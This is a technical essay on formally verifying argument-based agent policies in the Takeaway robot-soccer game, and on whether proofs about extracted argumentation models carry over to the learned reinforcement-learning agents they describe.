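# Formal verification of argument-based agent policies, and whether the guarantees carry over to the learned agents

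## Argument-based policies and where they come from

An argument-based policy chooses a software agent's actions using a set of rules of the form "if this holds, do that". Several rules can apply at once and lead to different actions, so the policy also specifies which rules conflict and which are stronger. Such policies suit formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property, because a person or a program can reason through a few dozen readable rules in full. This is rarely possible for a large neural network. But the rules are often fitted to the recorded behavior of an agent that has already been trained. A proof about the rules is then not directly a proof about the agent that people care about.

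### States, policies and proofs

A state is a description of the agent's situation at one moment. For a player in a simulated football match it might be a list of distances and angles to the ball and the other players. An action is one of the moves open to the agent in that state, and a policy is the rule that picks one: in symbols, a function π from the set of states to the set of actions. (Some policies give each action a probability instead of picking one outright.)

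Reinforcement learning produces a policy by trial and error. The agent acts, its environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The resulting policy is usually a large collection of learned numbers. It may perform very well, but it is hard to tell from those numbers why the agent acts as it does.

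Testing such an agent means running it and counting its mistakes. A thousand matches without a blunder are good evidence about similar matches, but weak evidence about unusual situations that never came up. A proof starts from the definition of the policy and covers every state to which the definition applies. Take a thermostat with the single rule "if the reading is below 18 degrees, switch the heater on". A one-line proof shows that the heater gets the signal at every reading below 18, even though there are infinitely many such readings. Proving that the room eventually gets warm would require assumptions about the heater, the windows and the weather.

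### Attack, defence and the grounded extension

The theory of conflicting advice used here goes back to Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). Dung sets aside the content of arguments and keeps only the conflicts between them. An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and an attack relation, which lists which argument attacks which. Dung's example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first says that the second's government is blocking negotiations by not recognising the first's government (argument i₁). The second replies that the first's government does not recognise the second's either (a). The first answers that the second's government is a terrorist one (i₂), which would justify not recognising it. Arguments i₁ and a attack each other, and i₂ attacks a.

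A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. The grounded extension, which contains the arguments a careful listener should accept, is the smallest set that is conflict-free, defends all its members and contains everything it defends.

For a finite framework, a simple procedure finds it, and *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) still uses the procedure in the same form. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that a set S defends. The procedure starts from the empty set and applies F repeatedly until the result stops changing. The first round collects the arguments that nothing attacks, and each later round adds whatever the accepted arguments now defend. In the quarrel, round one gives i₂. Round two adds i₁, because i₂ attacks the only argument that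 attacks i₁, and round three adds nothing.

The result is always unique, but it can be empty. In Dung's example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was not a pacifist because he was a Republican, and the other is that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The two arguments attack each other, so neither is free of attack in round one, and the procedure stops without accepting either. Dung calls this attitude sceptical. It is reasonable for someone who only has to judge the arguments, but an agent has to act, so a policy built on the grounded extension needs a default action for when the extension is empty.

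### Values, rankings and defeat

People who have to decide something usually break such a draw by caring about one consideration more than another. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon (2002) gives the example of two people arguing about income tax. One would raise it to promote equality, and the other would not, because enterprise deserves its reward. Each can accept that the other has a point, but the attack on raising the tax still fails for anyone who puts equality first.

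A value-based argumentation framework (VAF) adds three things to Dung's pair of arguments and attacks: a set of values, an assignment of one value to each argument, and a preference order over the values. Argument A defeats argument B when A attacks B and B's value is not preferred to A's. Dung's definitions then apply to the arguments and the attacks that succeed. *Argumentation Accelerated Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Gao and Toni, 2014) gives an example in which "Let's eat at home" promotes cheapness, "Let's eat out" promotes saving time, and each attacks the other. Without values, the grounded extension is empty. If cheapness is preferred, only the attack by "Let's eat at home" succeeds, so the grounded extension contains just that argument.

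Under Bench-Capon's definition, an attack fails only if the attacked argument's value is preferred to the attacker's. When two arguments of equal value attack each other, both attacks therefore succeed, and neither argument enters the grounded extension unless another argument defends it. *ORLA* (Otero, Craandijk and Bex, 2023), the source of the worked example below, has "at least as preferred" where Bench-Capon has "preferred". Read literally, this wording makes both attacks fail, so two tied arguments recommending opposite actions could both enter the grounded extension, and the agent would be instructed to do both at once. A proof about a policy with ties has to specify which convention it uses. Gao and Toni keep Bench-Capon's.

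When the values behind the arguments are unknown, ordering the arguments directly by strength serves the same purpose. Otero and colleagues call this order a ranking, and a strict ranking if no two arguments tie. Under a strict ranking, every defeat runs from a stronger argument to a weaker one, so defeats cannot form a cycle, and the strongest argument present has no defeater. The grounded extension is therefore nonempty whenever there is at least one argument. Atkinson and Bench-Capon prove a more general version in *Value-based Argumentation*, for any framework in which no cycle of attacks stays within a single value.

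### One decision, step by step

A VAF can serve as a policy if each argument is an action argument, which pairs a condition on the state with an action to take when the condition holds. An argument is applicable in a state if its condition holds there. In each state, the agent discards inapplicable arguments, works out the defeats among the rest, computes the grounded extension and does what the accepted arguments recommend.

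Otero and colleagues illustrate this with five arguments for a single agent. Arguments a and c recommend action x, b and d recommend y, and e recommends z. Two arguments attack each other when they recommend different actions, which gives eight conflicting pairs. The ranking from strongest to weakest is a, b, d, c, e, so in each conflicting pair only the stronger argument's attack counts as a defeat. The condition of b is false in the current state, so b is removed along with every attack to or from it.

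| Argument | Recommends | Applicable | Applicable arguments that defeat it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | yes | none | in, from round one |
| b | y | no | – | out of play |
| d | y | yes | a | out |
| c | x | yes | d | in, from round two |
| e | z | yes | a, d, c | out |

Round one accepts a, which has no defeater. Round two accepts c, because its only remaining defeater is d, and a defeats d. Argument e is never accepted, because a defeats it and nothing defeats a. The grounded extension is {a, c}, both members recommend x, and the agent does x.

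The agent would do x even without c, which ranks below d and is accepted only because a defeats d. The absence of b makes no difference either, since a would have defeated b as well. If a were inapplicable instead of b, b would be the strongest argument left and the agent would do y. With one agent, a strict ranking and attacks between all arguments for different actions, the strongest applicable argument always determines the action, but teams of agents are less simple.

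### The Takeaway game

Much of the work on argument-based policies uses Takeaway, a small football game based on Keepaway. UT Austin's *Learning to Play Keepaway* describes Keepaway as a subtask of robot soccer in which one team, the keepers, tries to hold on to the ball within a limited region while the other team, the takers, tries to win it. The game runs in the RoboCup soccer simulator, and an episode ends when the takers get the ball or it leaves the region. In Takeaway, which goes back to Iscen and Erogul's *A New Perspective to the Keepaway Soccer* (2008), the takers learn. The usual version has three takers against four keepers on a 40 × 40 field. The keepers follow a fixed hand-written strategy, and the takers score better when episodes are shorter.

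K1 is always the keeper with the ball, K2 is the keeper nearest to K1, and so on to K4. A taker has four actions. It can tackle the ball, or it can mark K2, K3 or K4, which means blocking the path of a pass to that keeper. Gao and Toni wrote five kinds of argument based on what a sensible player might advise. In the table, i stands for a taker and j for a keeper other than K1, and the thresholds come from Otero and colleagues.

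| Argument | Condition | Advice to taker i |
|---|---|---|
| TB(i) | i is the taker closest to K1 | tackle the ball |
| A(i,j) | of all takers, i makes the smallest angle with Kj as seen from K1 | mark Kj |
| C(i,j) | i is the taker closest to Kj | mark Kj |
| O(i,j) | Kj is open: every taker is more than 15° away from it as seen from K1 | mark Kj |
| F(i,j) | Kj is far: more than 15 units from every taker | mark Kj |

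Each taker has one tackling argument and four marking arguments for each of three keepers, which makes 13, and three takers make 39. (Gao and Toni put the threshold for "far" at 10 units. Two studies with the "same" arguments can thus disagree about when one of them applies.)

Two arguments attack each other if they recommend different actions to the same taker, because a taker can do only one thing at a time. They also attack each other if they recommend the same action to different takers, because Gao and Toni consider it wasteful to send two players to do one player's job. The expert ranks tackling first, smallest angle and closest taker joint second, then open keeper, then far keeper (TB > A = C > O > F).

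In one example state, taker 3 is nearest to the ball and also nearest to K2 and K4, by both angle and distance. Taker 2 is nearest to K3 by both measures. K3 is open and K4 is far, while K2 is neither. Thirteen arguments apply, but only two recommend an action for taker 1: O(1,3), to mark the open K3, and F(1,4), to mark the far K4. The expert's order ranks O above F, so it seems that taker 1 will mark K3.

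Under the grounded extension, taker 1 goes to K4. Round one accepts TB(3), so taker 3 tackles, and it accepts A(2,3) and C(2,3), so taker 2 marks K3. These arguments defeat O(1,3), since taker 1 would only duplicate taker 2's work, and every other rival of F(1,4), so round two accepts F(1,4). The team ends up sensibly spread out, but taker 1 has not followed the heuristic "mark an open keeper", although its condition held and nothing stronger in taker 1's own list applied.

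### What Gao and Toni proved

Gao and Toni proved that if the grounded extension of such a framework is not empty, at least one agent gets a recommendation, no agent gets two different actions, and no action goes to two agents. The last two results hold because two accepted arguments that broke either rule would attack each other. At least one of those attacks would survive the comparison of values, so the extension would not be conflict-free, which a grounded extension always is. The proofs cover every state, which playing any number of matches could not do.

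Another theorem, as Gao and Toni explain it, is too strong. It states that any action recommended to an agent must promote the highest value among that agent's own applicable arguments. Taker 1 in the state above is a counterexample, because its best applicable argument promotes the "open keeper" value but its recommended action rests on "far keeper". The proof assumes that if an agent's best argument is missing from the extension, that argument would defeat the agent's accepted ones unanswered. However, a teammate's accepted argument may already have defeated the best one. The error does no harm to the game, but it matters for verification, where one would like to show that an agent acts on its strongest advice.

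The tie between "smallest angle" and "closest taker" also causes a problem. Gao and Toni's companion paper, *Argumentation-Based Reinforcement Learning for RoboCup Soccer Takeaway* (2014), works through an example with two takers and five applicable arguments: TB(1), A(1,3), A(2,2), C(2,2) and C(2,3). Its published answer, that taker 1 tackles and taker 2 marks K2, does not follow from the tie as stated, even though the example is small enough to check by hand. C(2,3) and the two arguments for marking K2 defeat one another, and TB(1), the only argument accepted in round one, defeats none of them, so taker 2 gets no recommendation. The published answer does follow if "smallest angle" ranks strictly above "closest taker".

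### From advice for learners to models of learners

Gao and Toni originally wanted to help takers learn faster, not to verify their policies. Gao had already tried argument-based advice on Keepaway in 2012, with Toni and Robert Craven. In *Argumentation and Machine Learning*, Rago, Čyras and colleagues (2024) describe Gao and Toni's 2014 work as an extension of that study to several learning agents. The takers learned with SARSA(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a bonus reward for actions in line with the grounded extension. In 30 independent runs each for two and three takers, the advised takers ended episodes sooner than takers without advice. Gao's doctoral thesis, *Argumentation accelerated reinforcement learning* (2014), extended the method to a second learning algorithm and to other tasks.

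In those experiments, Gao and Toni also ran takers that did not learn and simply obeyed the arguments, tackling the ball whenever they had no recommendation. The learners had the same arguments and did much better. Gao and Toni take this as a sign that learning can correct errors in the advice, which is a fair reading. It also means that the learners had stopped obeying the arguments. The theorems describe what the framework recommends, but the agents that won the ball fastest were free to do something else.

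In *MARLeME* (2020), Kazhdan, Shams and Liò reversed the earlier approach. They began with takers that had already learned by ordinary reinforcement learning and used the arguments to describe them. They recorded the takers' trajectories, the sequences of states and actions from many episodes, and looked for the ranking of the expert's arguments that best reproduced the recorded choices. In this method, called model extraction, the trained taker is the original agent, the ranked arguments are the extracted model, and the model's fidelity is the share of sampled states in which the two choose the same action. Otero and colleagues objected that such a model is only an approximation. Their system, ORLA, learns a ranking directly by playing, without first training a neural or numerical agent. One of the rankings it learned differs from the expert's only in breaking the tie between angle and distance.

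Direct learning does not help someone who already has a trained agent and wants to use it. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest either replacing that agent with an extracted model where safety is critical, or studying the extracted model, possibly with automated tools that prove its properties, to learn about the original. The second use relies on their intuition that statistical properties of the original should appear in the extracted model if fidelity is high enough. Carrying a guarantee over to the original agent requires the reverse inference, from a property proved of the extracted model to a property of the original.

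## Deciding which property to prove

A proof needs an exact statement. Kazhdan and colleagues suggest automated proof for extracted models too large to read, but they inspected their own models by hand. They listed the five highest-ranked arguments advising each taker. Tackling came first for all three takers, so they concluded that tackling when nearest to the ball matters most to every taker. This summarises the lists fairly, but it is too loose to prove or refute because it doesn't specify what a taker must do in which states.

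Several exact statements could replace it. Some concern only the arguments and their attacks, while others also depend on the ranking, the teammates or the movement of the ball. To write them down, let G(s) be the grounded extension in state s, and let Recᵢ(s) be the set of actions that the arguments in G(s) recommend to taker i. The policy πᵢ(s) is the action that taker i takes, which is the recommended action if there is one and a default otherwise.

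| Property | Takeaway formula, for all states s and takers i | What a proof has to take into account | Makes sense for the original agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one recommendation | Recᵢ(s) has at most one member | attacks, treatment of ties | no |
| At least one recommendation | Recᵢ(s) is not empty | also conditions and ranking | no |
| No permanently overruled argument | for each argument A, some state s has A in G(s) | conditions, attacks, ranking | no |
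| Following a heuristic | if i is nearest to K1 and no teammate is equally near, πᵢ(s) = tackle | also the default action | yes |
| No duplicate marking | if k is another taker, πᵢ(s) and πₖ(s) are not both "mark Kj" | all takers' policies, what each taker observes | yes |
| Stability | πᵢ(s) is the same under rankings R and R′ | every ranking in a chosen set | no |
| Safety | at no point in a match does an unmarked keeper receive a pass | also the keepers, the ball and the simulator | yes |
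| Liveness | every match eventually ends | also the keepers, the ball and the simulator | yes |

The last column matters for whether a guarantee carries over to the learned agent. A taker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has inputs and actions, but no arguments, grounded extension or ranking. A statement about Recᵢ can therefore be true of the extracted model and have no counterpart in the original agent, while a statement about πᵢ always has a counterpart, though it may be false there.

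### What the framework recommends

The proof that no taker gets two recommendations uses only the attack rule and the convention that both attacks succeed in a tie. The result therefore still holds under any change to the ranking or to thresholds such as the 15 degrees that define an open keeper. It also holds for the extracted models of Kazhdan and colleagues, which keep the same attack rule and have a strict ranking, so ties never occur.

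The property "at least one recommendation" fails more easily. In Takeaway, some taker is always nearest to K1, so some argument always applies. Under a strict ranking, the team therefore always gets at least one recommendation, but individual takers may get none. If K2, K3 and K4 stand close together, taker 3 stands between them and K1, and takers 1 and 2 are well off to one side, then taker 3 is nearest to every keeper by both angle and distance, and no keeper is open or far. Takers 1 and 2 then have no applicable arguments, so no ranking can give them a recommendation.

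In such a state, takers without a recommendation follow their default. Gao and Toni's non-learning takers tackled the ball by default, so all three would run at K1. This is consistent with the theorem that the framework never recommends the same action to two takers, because two of the three have no recommendation. A property about what the takers do should be stated in terms of πᵢ, and its proof should include the default.

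To prove that no argument is permanently overruled, it is enough to find one state for each argument in which it applies and is not defeated. A large share of a policy's arguments can fail this test. In Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, Kazhdan and colleagues divided position and velocity into 20 ranges each. They wrote one argument for every combination of ranges and each of three actions, 1,200 in all. Each state falls into a single combination, so exactly three arguments apply, each for a different action. Under a strict ranking, the strongest of the three always defeats the other two, so 800 of the 1,200 arguments never have any effect. This is harmless in a list generated by brute force, but if an expert had written the arguments, one that could never win would suggest a mistake in its condition or rank.

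### Three readings of "follows the expert's heuristics"

Following a heuristic has the general form

for all s: if C(s) and not E(s), then π(s) = a,

where C is the heuristic's condition, E collects the exceptions and a is the recommended action. For tackling, C is "taker i is nearest to K1", and E covers the rare case in which two takers are exactly equally near. The exceptions have to describe states, and the expert should write them down before looking at the policy. If E could include "the policy does something else here", every policy would pass. A policy also passes trivially if no state satisfies C without E, so it is worth exhibiting at least one that does.

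The formula covers one heuristic, but an expert usually supplies a set of them, so "the agent follows the expert's heuristics" can mean at least three things.

One property to prove is that the agent obeys a particular rule, taking the recommended action in every state where the rule's condition holds. This is sensible to require for one important rule, but an agent cannot obey all the rules at once. In the previous section's example state, taker 3 was nearest to the ball, to K2 and to K4, while K3 was open and K4 was far. Seven arguments applied to taker 3 in that state, and together they recommended all four of its possible actions.

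An agent *obeys the whole order* if, in every state, it takes the action that follows from the expert's full framework and ranking. The comparison must use the team's framework rather than the taker's own list of priorities, because a teammate's argument may already have defeated the taker's best one. This test is strict enough to fail the ranking learned by Otero and colleagues that still puts tackling first and differs from the expert's only in separating "smallest angle" from "closest taker".

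*Staying within the advice* means that whenever at least one heuristic applies to the agent, it takes an action that one of them recommends. This reading is permissive enough that taker 3 in the state above could have done anything. Accepted arguments are always applicable, so any policy that acts on them satisfies this reading whatever its ranking, except where the default takes over. Proving it about an extracted model therefore reveals almost nothing. Checking it on the original agent would be more informative, because that agent can act against all the advice.

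A policy can break the most important rule, "tackle if you are nearest", even if an applicable argument supports every action it takes. Suppose a taker marks whenever any marking argument applies, choosing the lowest-numbered keeper if there are several, and tackles only when the tackling argument is the only one that applies. When this taker is nearest to K1 and K3 is open, which is a very common kind of state, it marks a keeper and leaves K1 with the ball.

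Real extracted models can look like this. When Otero and colleagues applied the extraction method of Kazhdan and colleagues to takers they had trained themselves, the ranking for taker 1 put four arguments for marking K4 above tackling, and taker 3's ranking did the same for K3. In the original study, tackling came first for all three takers. A report that both sets of extracted takers "follow the expert's heuristics" would be true only in the weakest sense and omit the main difference between them.

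### Teams and changes of ranking

Even when the default is to tackle, Gao and Toni's theorem does not guarantee that two extracted takers never mark the same keeper, because it assumes that all takers use one framework with one ranking. The extracted takers of Kazhdan and colleagues each build a framework and evaluate it with their own table of argument values. Suppose taker 3 is tackling, taker 1 makes the smallest angle with K3, taker 2 is the closest taker to K3, and nothing else applies to takers 1 and 2. If taker 1's table ranks A(1,3) above C(2,3) and taker 2's table reverses that order, each concludes that it should mark K3. Both then mark K3, even though each grounded extension is free of conflict. A proof of this property for separately extracted takers therefore has to cover their models together.

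The formula also has to specify what information the takers have. Gao and Toni let each taker judge from its own observations which of its arguments apply. It then infers its teammates' applicable arguments from what it observes or receives them in messages. Alternatively, one taker can do the whole calculation and tell the others what to do. "No duplicate marking" therefore depends on the takers' observations being consistent or on their messages arriving, and the formula should state that assumption.

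Stability means that the decision stays the same under every ranking someone might reasonably have chosen. This matters because an expert may be unsure of the ranking, and Gao and Toni note that their method also works with rankings that change over time. Breaking the tie between angle and distance can change the decision. In the two-taker example from Gao and Toni's companion paper, taker 2 gets no recommendation under the tie but marks K2 if angle ranks above distance. Ranking distance above angle also leaves taker 2 without a recommendation, because its two "closest taker" arguments, one for marking K2 and one for marking K3, defeat each other.

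Such differences can affect results. In 1,000 matches on the 40 × 40 field, Otero and colleagues measured an average of 9.68 seconds with the expert's ranking and 8.67 with the learned ranking that puts angle first. The averages were 7.06 and 7.19 seconds on a 30 × 30 field, and 13.27 and 13.29 on a 60 × 60 field. The advantage therefore appeared only on the field where the learning took place. Their numerical values were 36 for tackling, 25 for smallest angle, 23 for closest taker, 14 for open keeper and 12 for far keeper, and they treat the gaps as a rough guide to relative strength. A stability check could start by swapping smallest angle with closest taker, and open keeper with far keeper, since the values in each pair are only two points apart.

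### Properties of a whole match

A closed-loop property concerns the whole sequence of states that the policy and its environment produce together, whereas everything so far has concerned one decision at a time. Safety means that something bad never happens, and liveness means that something good eventually does. In Takeaway, a desirable liveness property for the takers is that every match ends.

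Good individual decisions do not ensure this. If taker 1 marks K2, taker 2 marks K3, taker 3 marks K4 and K1 keeps the ball, every taker has exactly one job and no two takers share one, but the match goes on forever. Otero and colleagues faced a similar problem during training, when poor early rankings could produce takers that never tried to win the ball. Their program stopped a match after ten seconds without a pass and added a 20-second penalty.

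A rule that the nearest taker always tackles would rule out this standoff, but it would not prove that the match ends, since K1 might pass in time whenever a taker approaches. Proving that also requires the keepers' passing strategy, the players' speeds and the way the simulator moves the ball. In Gao and Toni's experiments, takers chose a new action only every five simulator cycles of 100 milliseconds each, so a taker that has just become the nearest may keep marking a keeper for up to half a second, even if its policy chooses correctly at every decision point.

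### Beliefs in place of outcomes

Modelling the environment is often the most doubtful part of such a proof. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) proposes leaving most of that model out. Dennis and colleagues study systems with two layers, a control system that handles continuous quantities such as thrust and a decision-making program that works with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "thruster x is broken", and it may be false. They argue that the crucial property to verify is that this program never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

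In temporal logic, □ means "at all future moments", ◇ means "at some future moment", and B means "the agent believes". The proposal replaces the safety property □¬bad with □B¬bad and the liveness property ◇good with ◇B good.

They argue for this partly because of the limits on what can be proved. Nobody can prove how the real world will respond to an action, and a detailed model of the world contains assumptions, written in code, that users of the result may never see. But the agent's choices are finite and can be checked exhaustively. In many applications the program also replaces a human operator, so it makes sense to ask whether it decides as the operator would, given the same information.

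A proof about an agent's beliefs can be extended to outcomes by adding explicit assumptions. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped after an earthquake. The checker covered both the case where the robot's sensors report a person and the case where they do not, at every step. It verified that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then added three assumptions: the sensors report a person exactly when the robot is in the same square, the robot is always where it believes it is, and the person stays still. With these added, it follows that the robot eventually finds the person. Without the last assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot is not in.

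The method also found mistakes in a satellite control program that its developers had already tested in simulation and on physical models. The checker found cases the program didn't handle, including one in which news of a broken thruster arrived after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre. The developers added plans to handle these cases.

The wording of a property needs care. Dennis and colleagues explain □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that sentence corresponds to □¬B bad. The two differ when the agent has no opinion. A car whose distance sensor has stopped sending readings never believes that it is too close, but it doesn't believe that it is at a safe distance either. Dennis and colleagues make a similar slip in one of their team properties, that the lead satellite never believes it has assigned another satellite to two positions. As printed,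 the formula means that a satellite assigned to the left is not also assigned to both the middle and the right, which would permit left and middle together. Changing "and" to "or" gives the intended meaning.

The approach doesn't verify that the agent's beliefs are true. In Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control example, the checker proved that the car accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. Loos and colleagues had already proved that a particular formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. Together the results are strong, provided that the car calculates "safe" correctly. If a sensor misses the car in front, the program can satisfy the property and still cause a crash. The checker did try contradictory inputs, such as a driver who accelerates and brakes at once, so the proof covers how the program responds to bad data, but not what then happens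 on the road. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that sensors probably cannot be guaranteed correct. They would like to prove probabilistic statements, for instance about an agent whose sensors are right 98% of the time.

The Takeaway formulas about πᵢ have the same limitation, because s is the state as the taker perceives it. Two takers with slightly wrong distance estimates may each conclude that it is nearest to K1. Both then tackle, even though each is following the heuristic.

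### Arguments that gain and lose strength

Safety and liveness can also describe the arguments themselves. *Safety, Oscillation, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (Ganguly, Mendez and Kampik, 2026) considers arguments with numerical strengths. Each argument has an initial strength, usually between 0 and 1, and other arguments can attack or support it. A formula combines these influences into a final strength. The arguments and the relations between them form a graph, and a chain is a sequence of such graphs, for example as a debate adds arguments.

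An argument is safe if its final strength reaches a given credibility threshold in every graph of the chain, and live if it reaches the threshold in the last graph. It oscillates if its strength crosses the threshold along the chain. Under these definitions, every safe argument is also live. In general, though, a system can satisfy a safety property without satisfying a liveness property. For example, a match may never end even if no unmarked keeper ever receives a pass.

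A Takeaway match produces something similar to a chain, since different arguments apply from one state to the next. The definitions do not fit it exactly, because they cover only arguments that appear in every graph, and TB(1) is missing from the graph whenever another taker is nearer to K1.

Ganguly and colleagues can guarantee that, under a broad class of strength formulas, existing arguments keep their final strengths if no new argument attacks or supports them. In that case, an argument that is credible at the end was credible throughout. Otherwise, the effects of changing even one number can be hard to follow. In their example, they raise one argument's strength from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, and its effect on two other arguments changes direction along the way.

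A smaller example shows how this can happen. Suppose an argument f of strength x supports three arguments whose initial strength is 0. Two of them attack an argument a, and the third supports it. Under DFQuAD, the formula Ganguly and colleagues use in their examples, each of the three ends up with strength x. If a starts at 0.2, its final strength is 0.2 × (1 − x(1 − x)), which is 0.182 at x = 0.1, 0.15 at x = 0.5, and 0.182 again at x = 0.9. With a threshold of 0.175, a is live but not safe, and checking only x = 0.1 and x = 0.9 would miss the drop.

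Frameworks without numbers have a similar difficulty, because a newly applicable argument can rescue one argument by defeating another. Ganguly and colleagues therefore present their definitions as tools for analysing particular chains. An agent's chain depends on what the environment does and how the agent's actions change it, so a guarantee for every match would still require a model of the environment.

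## Proving by hand that an agent follows an expert heuristic

A Takeaway match has infinitely many possible states, so nobody can prove that an agent follows a heuristic by working out the grounded extension in each one. But under a strict ranking, the extension's structure is simple enough that we only need to check a few arguments. Given two lemmas, the proof for "tackle the ball if you are the closest taker" is one paragraph long.

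### A single agent

The first lemma covers one agent with a strict ranking, where two arguments attack each other if and only if they recommend different actions.

*Lemma 1.* Let m be the strongest applicable argument in some state. Under these assumptions, the grounded extension in that state consists of m and every other applicable argument that recommends the same action as m.

*Proof.* Under a strict ranking, an argument can defeat only weaker arguments. Nothing defeats m, so it enters the extension in round one. An applicable argument for a different action conflicts with m and is weaker, so m defeats it and keeps it out of the extension. The remaining case is an argument c for the same action as m. Any argument that defeats c is for a different action, so m defeats it. Thus m defends c against every defeater, and c enters by round two.

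The policy is therefore an ordered list of rules. The agent takes the action of the first rule whose condition holds. To prove that it follows a heuristic, one checks that no higher-ranked rule recommending a different action can apply at the same time as the heuristic's own rule. Gao and Toni's theorem that an agent always acts on its highest applicable value holds here, although it fails for teams.

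The Mountain Car policy that Kazhdan and colleagues extracted has this form. Suppose an expert advises pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving. Ten of the 20 velocity ranges cover motion to the right, which gives 200 combinations with the 20 position ranges. The policy follows the advice for rightward motion if "push right" ranks highest of the three applicable arguments in all 200. Checking motion to the left takes another 200 look-ups.

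### A team

A single list for the whole team is enough, but a separate list for each taker is not, because a taker's strongest argument can lose to a teammate's.

*Lemma 2.* If the ranking is strict, defeats form no cycle, and we can build the grounded extension by going through the applicable arguments from strongest to weakest, accepting each one unless an already accepted argument defeats it.

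*Proof.* Arguments defeat only arguments ranked below them, so there are no cycles. We show by induction down the ranking that the procedure accepts exactly the arguments in the grounded extension. Suppose this holds for every argument stronger than X, which includes all of X's defeaters. If the extension contains one of these defeaters, the procedure rejects X, and the extension excludes X because it is conflict-free. If the extension contains none of them, the procedure has rejected them all, so it accepts X. The procedure rejects an argument only when an accepted argument defeats it, so the accepted arguments defend X. Those arguments are stronger than X, so they are in the extension. The extension contains every argument it defends, so it contains X.

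Dung proves a more general result about well-founded frameworks, which have no endless sequence of arguments in which each one attacks the one before. In such a framework, no argument is undecided, meaning that each is either in the grounded extension or attacked by a member of it. An undecided argument would need an undecided attacker, which would need another, and so on without end. A framework with finitely many arguments and no attack cycles is well-founded, because every such sequence in it must end.

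In Takeaway, whether two arguments conflict depends only on which taker they advise and what they advise it to do, so all the arguments for "taker 1 marks K3" have the same attackers. In any state, the applicable ones are either all in the extension or all out of it. If the strongest is in, it defeats every conflicting argument that ranks between it and the weaker ones. If it is out, the accepted argument that defeats it also defeats the weaker ones.

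The 39 arguments thus reduce to 12 possible assignments, since each of three takers could do any of four jobs. Each assignment is as strong as the strongest applicable argument for it. Lemma 2's procedure goes down this shorter list and gives a taker a job if both are still free.

Dung analyses a close relative of this procedure, the stable marriage problem, which is to pair up men and women so that no man and woman would both rather have each other than their own partners. Each possible couple is an argument, and one couple attacks another if they share a person who prefers the first. The stable sets of marriages are exactly the conflict-free sets of couples that attack every couple outside them. Takers and jobs can replace the men and women, although some couples are unavailable because no argument for them applies. All preferences come from one ranking, so there is only one stable set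 of assignments. No assignment outside this set outranks both its taker's actual assignment and the assignment that fills its job.

### A condition to check

Let H be the argument that expresses the heuristic for taker i. Lemma 2 gives a sufficient condition for the taker to follow it.

The proof covers every state where the heuristic's condition holds and no exception applies. It must show that in each of these states, argument H is applicable and any higher-ranked argument that attacks H either does not apply or loses to an argument in the grounded extension.

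If this is true, no accepted argument defeats H when the procedure reaches it, so the procedure accepts H. It does not accept any argument for taker i to do something else, because such an argument conflicts with H. The taker therefore has exactly one recommendation and acts on it, so it never uses the default action.

The words "in the grounded extension" matter in part (b). In the earlier example with arguments a to e, d defeats c, but c is still in the extension because a defeats d, so d's defeat of c doesn't make c harmless. Checking (b) can therefore require showing that a still stronger argument is in the extension, by applying the same test further up the ranking. This process ends because the ranking has a top.

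In Takeaway, the condition is also nearly necessary. If H applies but stays out, every other argument for the same assignment stays out too, and the taker can perform the recommended action only by default. So a state that fails the check is a real counterexample unless the default action is the recommended one.

### Tackling in the first extracted model

In the model that Kazhdan and colleagues extracted, tackling ranks first among each taker's own arguments. The property to prove is that taker i tackles whenever it is nearer to K1 than either teammate is.

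*Proof.* Fourteen arguments attack TB(i). Twelve of them recommend that taker i mark a keeper, and taker i ranks these below TB(i), so they can't defeat it. The other two recommend that a teammate tackle. Each applies only when that teammate is nearest to K1, but in these states taker i is nearest. No applicable argument defeats TB(i), so it enters the extension in round one and taker i tackles.

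The proof uses one fact about the ranking and one about the conditions of the tackling arguments. It holds for any ranking of the other arguments among themselves, and for any angles and distances that count as "open" and "far". It also covers the strict ranking that Otero and colleagues learned directly by playing, which puts tackling first for all three takers. In that case the model itself controls the takers, so the proof applies directly to the agents that play.

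The proof rests on some assumptions. Kazhdan and colleagues published only the five strongest arguments that advise each taker. Each taker also ranks 26 arguments that advise its teammates, but the table omits their ranks. This omission does not affect the proof, because only two of the 26 attack TB(i), and neither applies.

The published table omits ranks needed to prove or refute the next heuristic on taker 1's list, A(1,3), which advises taker 1 to mark K3 if it makes the smallest angle with K3. Suppose taker 1 has the smallest angle and is not nearest to K1. TB(1), A(2,3) and A(3,3) then do not apply, but "closest taker", "open keeper" and "far keeper" can each still send taker 2 or taker 3 to K3, and the ranks of these six arguments are unknown. If C(2,3) ranks above A(1,3), taker 1 will leave K3 to taker 2 whenever taker 2 is closest to K3 and has no stronger job.

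Two takers may also be equally near to K1. Gao and Toni define the nearest taker as the one that minimises the distance, which doesn't pick out a single taker in this case. What happens depends on the program:

- If it counts both takers as nearest, TB(1) and TB(2) both apply, and each taker consults its own ranking. Should taker 1 rank TB(2) higher and taker 2 rank TB(1) higher, each will leave the ball to the other. With the opposite preferences, both will tackle.
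- If it requires a taker to be strictly nearer than the rest, neither argument applies.
- If it picks the lower-numbered taker, only TB(1) applies, and the proof works for taker 1.

Two distances are rarely exactly equal when positions are continuous, but a program that rounds distances will produce more ties. The property's exception covers all of them.

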